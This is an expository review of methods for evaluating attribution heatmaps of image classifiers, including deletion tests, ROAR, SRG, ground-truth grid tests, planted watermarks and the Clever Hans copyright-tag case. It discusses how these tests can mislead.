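In a signed map, the lowest-ranked pixels are those that count against the class, so deleting them first can improve the network's answers. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) found in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* that replacing the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels in images of handwritten digits with the dataset's average value raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.6%.

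When the network only had to distinguish zeros from ones, it still reached 99.5% accuracy with two of the 784 pixels left. Subramanian and colleagues computed their rankings from the correct label of each image, so the choice of which two pixels to keep may have revealed the label. The high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the map had found the two pixels that matter. The results also depended on the value used to fill the deleted pixels. With the lowest pixel value in place of the average, accuracy on the two-pixel images was 78.7%, and filling with the highest value reversed the effects of the two deletion orders.

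### Forty setups and too many rankings

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show how much a ranking of methods can depend on these choices. The table ranks three methods, best first, under two fills. One uses patches from random training images, and the other uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint in something plausible. "Gradient" means the absolute value of the plain gradient.

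| Fill | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Training patches | integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated gradients comes either first or last. Changing the fill reverses its position, and so does changing the order of deletion.

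In the full experiment, Blücher and colleagues tested 40 setups, combining five fills, four patch sizes (from 25 to 5,000 patches per image) and two versions of ResNet-50. In each setup, they ranked five attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings when they deleted the most influential patches first and 23 when they deleted the least influential first. They point out that someone who wants to promote a particular method could choose a setup that suits it.

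To understand the rankings, the researchers sorted the setups by a score called R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope). For each setup, they deleted patches in random order, recorded the probability that the network still gave to its original class, and averaged that probability over the whole deletion. R-OMS measures how robust the network's prediction is to the deletions, not how far an image lies from the training data.

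That depends on the network as much as on the image. The two versions of ResNet-50 had the same architecture, but only the one trained with a newer procedure, which used heavily altered images, remained confident when average colours covered much of a photograph. Patches from other training images gave low scores despite being natural, apparently because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. The diffusion model's fills gave the highest scores. For a vision transformer, these scores were also close to those from leaving the covered patches out altogether, which supports using the diffusion model as a neutral fill.

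R-OMS helps explain why the two deletion orders conflict, because it is also the area that a random map would get. If R-OMS is 0.2, a map can improve on random by at most 0.2 when the most influential patches go first, since the area can't go below zero. When the least influential go first, the area can rise from 0.2 towards 1, an improvement of up to 0.8. With an R-OMS of 0.8, these two limits swap. Consistent with this, as R-OMS increased, the gaps between methods grew in the first order (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the second (−0.92). At low R-OMS scores, the random order outranked established methods.

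The proposed correction is to add up the improvements over random from both orders, which gives the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = (R-OMS − area with most influential first) + (area with least influential first − R-OMS)

R-OMS cancels, so SRG is the area between the two curves. Samek and colleagues had defined the same quantity in their appendix, but it hadn't been widely adopted. In the four-patch example, random deletion averages 4.0. Map A improves on it by 1.2 and 0.8, which total 2.0, and map B by 0.8 and 1.6, which total 2.4, so map B ranks first. If the eyes were worth 9 together and the nose 1, the same calculation would rank map A first.

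SRG reduced the number of rankings across the 40 setups to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two separate improvements. Blücher and colleagues say that this resolves the disagreement. This is a slight overstatement, since seven rankings remain. The result also concerns only agreement between setups, which could all give the same ranking and still measure the wrong thing. All 40 used the same photographs and architecture.

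### Does the test favour occlusion maps?

Pixel flipping covers patches just as occlusion does, so the test may be circular. Both treat covering a patch as equivalent to removing it, and any artifact of the fill that affects an occlusion map will also affect the test.

Pixel flipping leaves earlier patches covered as it deletes more, so only the first deletion repeats an occlusion measurement. Later deletions cover combinations of patches, which one-patch occlusion does not measure. If the test instead restored each patch before covering the next, it would repeat the occlusion measurement throughout, and an occlusion map made with the same patches and fill would be the best possible by definition.

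In the four-patch example, occlusion scores each eye 6, the nose 4 and the grass 0, so it ranks both eyes above the nose. Deleting the highest-ranked patches first gives an average of 3.6, and deleting the lowest-ranked first gives 5.2. The Shapley ranking does better in both orders, with 3.2 and 5.6, even though the test uses the same patches and fill as the occlusion map. Once one eye is deleted, the other contributes nothing, but the occlusion map still ranks it second. If each patch contributed independently, the occlusion ranking would be the best possible in both orders. Occlusion's built-in advantage is therefore largest for models that behave additively, and for those models LRP-0 already gives the same scores as zero-fill occlusion.

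A benchmark by Blücher and colleagues fits this reasoning. They divided each image into 25 patches and used a classical algorithm to fill the deleted ones by extending the surrounding colours. For methods that score single pixels, they averaged the scores within each patch.

| Method | SRG |
|---|---:|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average-colour fill | 0.40 |
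| LRP | 0.35 |
| One-patch occlusion, same fill as the test | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

One-patch occlusion used the same patches and fill as the test but still didn't beat LRP. The difference of 0.02 is too small to rank the two methods on 100 photographs, but if the test were strongly circular, occlusion should have scored much better than LRP. LRP-0 would have scored about the same as gradient × input, so LRP's 0.35 must come from other propagation rules.

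Circularity could raise the scores of Shapley values more, because they too average over many combinations of covered patches. When the researchers gave them a different fill from the test's, their SRG fell by up to 0.07 but stayed above LRP's in the table. The researchers take this as reassurance that the fill doesn't dominate the result, which is reasonable for the fill alone. But the Shapley values still use the test's 25 patches and still measure how the network responds when several are missing. The paper's broader claim, that occlusion-based maps are significantly more faithful than pixel-wise ones, holds in this table for Shapley values but not for one-patch occlusion.

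### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on the damaged ones. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If a map is good, deleting its highest-scoring pixels should remove the useful information and lower the accuracy. ROAR requires a very large amount of computation, because they repeated the training five times for each method and each share of deleted pixels.

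Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held enough information to tell most classes apart, so missing information alone can't explain the original network's drop in accuracy.

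Hooker and colleagues showed why this matters with an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 inputs carried information. They deleted the useless inputs first, following the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had deleted all 12 useless inputs.

On photographs, maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random choice at picking which pixels to delete, and were often worse. They also failed to beat an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of the image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of those scores, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Deleting the pixels these two ranked highest tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods'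 choices were scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues didn't test LRP or occlusion.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, while the maps explain the original one. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their collars, and a map correctly highlights the collars. After ROAR deletes them, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their faces. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that inputs can be redundant. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative to the original network, and that testing several levels of deletion can reveal redundancy. But in the collar example, accuracy would drop only after the faces were deleted too, and the original network never used the faces.

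A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the deleted area. For example, deleting exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped patch of grey. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) finds that this leakage strongly affects the results of deletion tests. It might partly explain why some maps did worse than random in ROAR, since scattered random holes have no informative shape. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the classes in a dataset than to checking a map of one network's prediction.

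### Whether the measures agree

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) compared several measures, including deletion and insertion, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Deletion removed the most influential pixels first, while insertion started from a blank image and added them first. If the fill is the same, an image with the top tenth of its pixels inserted is identical to one with the bottom nine tenths deleted. Insertion therefore produces the same images as deleting the least influential pixels first, but in reverse order, and gives the same area under the curve.

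The table shows their results for ResNet-50, with average colour as the fill. The last column is the difference between the two areas, which corresponds to SRG. The paper doesn't calculate this difference.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RISE | 0.132 | 0.499 | 0.367 |
| LRP | 0.076 | 0.440 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.492 | 0.327 |
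| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| Sliding-square occlusion | 0.107 | 0.255 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.168 | 0.064 |

Integrated gradients came first on deletion and fifth on insertion, while Grad-CAM came last on deletion and second on insertion. Much of this seems to depend on how scattered the high scores are. Deleting scattered pixels damages the whole image, but inserting them doesn't produce anything recognisable. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the integrated gradients maps, which added no information about the network, insertion improved from 0.237 to 0.377 and deletion worsened from 0.062 to 0.131. Occlusion again showed no sign of a circular advantage. It did worse than LRP on both measures, although its coarse maps may have scored worse because the test deleted single pixels.

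The paper also reports that maps that do well on insertion tend to do badly on deletion. For each method, the researchers ranked the photographs by how well their maps did on each measure. The correlations between the two rankings were between −0.62 and −0.84. The researchers conclude that the two measures are based on opposite definitions of a good explanation.

Differences in how difficult the images are could produce the same result. Suppose deleting or inserting pixels in random order gives an area of 0.3 for one photograph and 0.6 for another, because the network recognises the second from fewer pixels. If each photograph's map improves on random by 0.1 on both measures, the deletion areas are 0.2 and 0.5 and the insertion areas are 0.4 and 0.7. The second map looks worse on deletion and better on insertion, although both maps are equally good relative to random. Subtracting each photograph's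 random area would show how much of the conflict is real. The nearly opposite rankings that Binder and colleagues found for deletion and randomization are firmer evidence of a conflict between measures, because they compare methods rather than photographs.

Variants of the same measure that used different fills, or regions instead of single pixels, correlated at 0.76 to 0.96. The pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object, had almost no correlation with deletion or insertion. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that it is a poor measure of explanations. But five of the six methods passed it on 82% to 92% of the photographs, which left little variation for the other measures to correlate with.

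Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, try to combine what the two deletion orders measure in a single score, MSI. It takes into account whether the highlighted part of an image is sufficient for the prediction and how small that part is. MSI ranges from −2 to 1, and the lowest value would require a network that is always right when the whole image is hidden and always wrong when it is visible.

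One prediction can also have several valid explanations. If either of two patches is enough to recognise a dog, a small map that highlights only one of them is sufficient, but deleting that patch doesn't change the output. The map would do well on insertion and badly at the start of deletion. Singh and colleagues caution that a low MSI doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because there may be alternative explanations or the task may need a larger visible area.

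## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion tests rank maps without a known correct map. Researchers who build the model or the images themselves can know part of the answer in advance, such as that one part of an image can't affect the output, or which object a question is about. But the pixels a model uses can differ from the pixels that are informative about the label, even in a model with only two pixels.

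### A pixel that contains only noise

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) starts from a purely linear network and from data that mix a signal with a distractor, which is noise unrelated to the label. Take two pixels, a label y that is 1 or −1, and noise n that affects both pixels equally:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y. But subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise, so the best model is

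f = x₁ − x₂ = y

A correct explanation of this model has to give x₂ a weight of −1, because without x₂ the noise would distort the model's predictions. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.

The model is linear, so LRP-0 and zero-fill occlusion give the same scores, each pixel's weight times its value:

| Label | Noise | Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
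| 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| 1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) |

The label and the output are 1 in every row, but the noise determines which pixel seems to support the label. All three maps describe the model's arithmetic correctly, and they mislead only readers who think they show where the information about the label is.

For the pixels (4, 3), the z⁺-rule gives x₁ the whole output and x₂ nothing. This matches the answer this reader wanted only because the label was added to the first pixel. If the label is subtracted instead, so that x₁ = n − y, the best model is x₂ − x₁. With a label of 1 and noise of 3, the pixels are then (2, 3), and the z⁺-rule gives the whole output to x₂, which contains only noise.

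The weights also depend on the noise. If the noise reaches x₂ at half strength, the model needs weights of 1 and −2, although the signal hasn't changed. According to *Learning how to explain neural networks*, the weights mainly serve to cancel the distractor, so they needn't point in the direction of the signal. The paper's method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by an estimate of how strongly the input varies with the output. In this example the estimate is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero. The scores correctly identify the pixel with the signal, but they don't show that the model would work badly without x₂.

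### Photographs that can't affect the output

In larger networks, it is easier to know what a network can't be using. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested occlusion and other methods on this basis, and their extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP. They joined four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two grid, choosing only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They then computed a map for the class of one photograph and measured how much of the positive score fell on it:

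L = (positive scores in the photograph's cell) / (positive scores in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1, and a map with equal scores everywhere gets 0.25.

A weakness of this test, the grid pointing game, is that the network processes the whole grid, so another photograph may also affect the logit. In one grid with two kinds of dog, the occlusion map for the first dog highlighted both. The map may well be correct, because the dogs look alike enough for the second to raise the first one's logit.

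Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version called DiFull, in which each of the four photographs passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification layers, so the other three can't affect its logit. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. A method that highlights both is responding to the class rather than to the network's connections.

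The main experiments used VGG19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. Rao and colleagues applied every method to the input pixels and to deeper layers. A method applied to a deeper layer explains only the part of the network above that layer.

| Method | Grid game, pixels | Grid game, last convolutional layer | DiFull, usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z⁺-rule in most convolutional layers | high | high | near-perfect |
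| Gradient × input | little better than chance | high | near-perfect |
| Sliding-square occlusion | good for about half the grids | much better than at the pixels | near-perfect |
| RISE | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Grad-CAM | poor | high | highlights both copies of the class |

Occlusion does well on DiFull by construction, since covering a disconnected photograph leaves the output unchanged. It can go wrong only at the borders, because the squares were 16 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, so a square that straddled a border could spread its score 8 pixels into the neighbouring photograph. At deeper layers the squares were larger relative to the feature maps, and occlusion's results got slightly worse. RISE did badly because its random masks often cover pixels in several photographs at once, and those pixels share the credit.

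Much of the difference between methods in the grid game came from the layer at which each was applied. When gradient × input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion were all applied at the last convolutional layer, their localization scores were strongly correlated, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. Comparing a Grad-CAM map from that layer with an occlusion map from the pixels is therefore unfair to occlusion, because only the occlusion map covers the whole network.

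### Which version of LRP did well

LRP was the best method overall, but only with suitable rules. The successful version used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. Rao and colleagues also replaced the z⁺-rule with LRP-γ and varied γ. The maps located the photograph well with γ at 0.1 or 0.25, as they had with the z⁺-rule, but poorly with γ at 0, 0.001 or 0.01, especially at the pixels.

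Rao and colleagues' explanation makes the good result less impressive. LRP-ε already finds the right photograph at the last layer. If the rules for the convolutional layers pass on only positive contributions, they preserve the signs from the last layer down to the pixels but leave out the negative contributions that the network computes along the way. The good score therefore mostly measures how well LRP works in the upper layers. This fits the evidence from class insensitivity that composite LRP can identify the right object but is much less reliable about the details within it.

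Even LRP's near-perfect score on DiFull depends on how the network is written. Suppose the connected photograph contributes 2 to a neuron, and the activations in the disconnected photographs add up to 10. Rao and colleagues insert a layer with two extra neurons, which output 10 and −10. These outputs cancel in the next layer, so the original neuron still receives 2 and the network computes the same function. But the z⁺-rule ignores the −10 and divides relevance in the ratio 2 to 10, so five sixths of it goes to photographs that have no effect. When they did this to VGG19, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs.

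LRP-0 would give the two extra neurons relevances of opposite sign, which cancel as they are propagated back toward the input. The occlusion map stays the same. The example shows that a good DiFull score on one network doesn't guarantee a good score on another that computes the same function. It doesn't show that the z⁺-rule makes this mistake often, because nobody trains networks with such a layer on purpose.

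In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input, so the poor pixel-level result applies to it too. Rao and colleagues found that blurring these noisy maps helped on VGG19, with positive scores gathering on the correct photograph and negative ones outside it. Blurring cancels nearby scores of opposite sign, leaving approximately the region's total contribution. The rank correlation with Grad-CAM's localization scores at the last layer rose from 0.20 to 0.44 on VGG19, but only from 0.10 to 0.18 on ResNet-152.

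They traced this difference to batch normalization, which centres activations around zero and so makes the signs of contributions nearly random. Blurring also stopped helping when they used a VGG19 with batch normalization. LRP-0 maps can therefore contain usable information about regions even when individual pixels look like noise, but not in every architecture.

For every method in the table, DiFull detects only scores in parts of the image that can't affect the output. A map that spread its scores evenly over the correct photograph would get a perfect result, even if the network relied on one small part of it.

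### Questions about a known object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them, such as what colour the small sphere is. The program that makes each scene also records where every object is, so the evaluation can check whether a heatmap highlights the object the question is about. A different question about the same scene has a different target, so a method can't succeed just by highlighting every object.

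The evaluation compared ten methods, and some of its results contradicted earlier comparisons. The z⁺-rule outperformed a composite rule, though Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results on photographs would lead us to expect the opposite. The related experiment by Samek and colleagues included no occlusion maps of the images for comparison.

The z⁺-rule can succeed on this benchmark even though its maps barely depend on the class, because the question is part of the network's input. Changing the question changes the activations, which the z⁺-rule uses to divide relevance. The map can therefore move from a sphere to a cube when the question changes, even if, as Sixt and Landgraf found, it stays the same when a different answer to the same question is explained. The benchmark is good evidence that a map depends on the question, but much weaker evidence that it explains the answer.

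The target object is also only an approximation of what the network uses. To answer a question about "the small sphere", a network may have to check that the other objects aren't small spheres, so some relevance on them could be correct. A network that answers accurately probably uses the target object, but we can't tell from the scene records whether it uses anything else.

### Planted watermarks

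A natural way to test whether a network's reliance on an artefact can be caught is to plant one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights.

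The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

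Networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs did much worse once this association disappeared, so they had been using the watermark. A map useful for finding such shortcuts should give the watermark more weight in these networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues tested LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a sampling method related to Shapley values) and deconvolution. They didn't test occlusion or composite LRP. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, whichever dataset the network was trained on.

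Across the networks trained on the first two datasets, the presence of the watermark explained 70% of the variation in this ratio for LRP-ε and 67% for LRP-αβ. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue during training explained only 3% for both. The ratio was highest for networks trained without the watermark. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend more on visual salience, meaning how much a structure stands out, than on the structure's usefulness for the task.

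This is a serious failure for finding shortcuts, because the watermark is bright in the LRP maps for every network, and a viewer couldn't tell which network relied on it to recognise dogs. The result is weaker evidence that the maps don't depend on the network. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.847 when most of the dog pictures had a watermark. The watermark evidently changed their outputs too, so some relevance on it may be correct. In the networks trained on the evenly divided data, it could also be acting as a suppressor, like x₂ in the two-pixel model.

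The ratio also doesn't include the signs of the scores. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" and one that subtracts it from the picture could have the same ratio. Clark and colleagues had every test picture both with and without the watermark, so a more direct test of faithfulness would compare the watermark's score with the change in the network's output between the two versions.

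### Brightness and the way colours become numbers

Clark and colleagues' strongest evidence for salience comes from repeating the experiment with the colour values inverted, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant light. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on the inverted values were about as accurate as before. But the pale watermark now consisted of low numbers, and LRP-ε gave it a lower ratio than the same area of an unmarked picture. LRP-αβ still gave the area a higher ratio when the watermark was there.

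For LRP-ε, this is the dark-pixel problem in trained networks. LRP-αβ seems to respond more to edges, which inverting the colours leaves in place.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. They converted 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles from red, green and blue into hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half the animal images and brightened half the vehicle images. Networks trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.968 when the same pattern held in the test images, but only 0.643 when brightness was unrelated to the class.

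In these networks, darkness was evidence for "animal", so the lightness channel should matter in dark images as well as bright ones. Yet both versions of LRP gave that channel a smaller share of the importance in darkened images and a larger share in brightened ones. They did the same in networks for which brightness had never been a clue. Training had some effect, because the gap between dark and bright images was wider in the networks that used brightness, particularly with LRP-αβ. Deconvolution was the only method that didn't follow this general pattern.

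All these results come from small convolutional networks and default settings. The zᴮ-rule and occlusion with a grey fill might each handle dark pixels better, but neither was part of the study.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Clark and colleagues chose a watermark because of a well-known case in which LRP seemed to expose a classifier's reliance on one. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of the image by how they differ from typical patches, combines the descriptions and passes them to a linear classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the neural network.

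In the LRP maps, the neural network's relevance fell on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The Fisher vector classifier's average map over many horse photographs was also strongest in that corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and people had used the collection for years without noticing the problem.

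Given what Clark and colleagues found, this map alone doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the tag. Text in a corner has sharp edges and stands out, so LRP might highlight it even if the classifier ignored it. The neural network's map is some evidence against this, because the tag in the same photograph got little relevance. But the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to rule this out.

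Editing the photographs gave a much clearer answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse", while the neural network's decision hardly changed. They then added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari that the classifier had correctly recognised as a car. Its answer changed to "horse". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.)

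The map suggested the hypothesis. Without it, nobody had a reason to edit that particular corner in a collection of 9,963 photographs. An occlusion map might have suggested the same thing, since cutting out the tag is itself a form of occlusion with one carefully chosen region. But removing the tag may also disturb the classifier in other ways. Inserting the tag into a picture of a car is a more demanding test, because the hypothesis predicted the answer "horse", while damage to the picture could produce any number of wrong answers.

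Even a successful edit shows only that the model uses the tag. Changing x₂ in the two-pixel model also changes the output, although the model needs x₂ to remove noise. To establish that the tag was a shortcut, researchers also had to find from the data that it appeared distinctively on horse photographs. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model that uses a watermark only as a suppressor could make the model worse.

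Some hypotheses drawn from maps are never tested. For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell mostly on the water, and Bach and colleagues inferred that the classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water. This is plausible, but testing it would require photographs of boats on land.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked for artefacts that people might miss when inspecting heatmaps one at a time. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), shrinks the LRP maps for a class and automatically groups those with similar patterns. It found four groups for horses, including two whose maps highlighted the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

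SpRAy also revealed an artefact in the neural network that earlier inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed. The network takes square images, so a program had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually a plain blue continuation of the sky, and some of the maps highlighted it. When the researchers changed how the program filled the padding, the network's output changed strongly.
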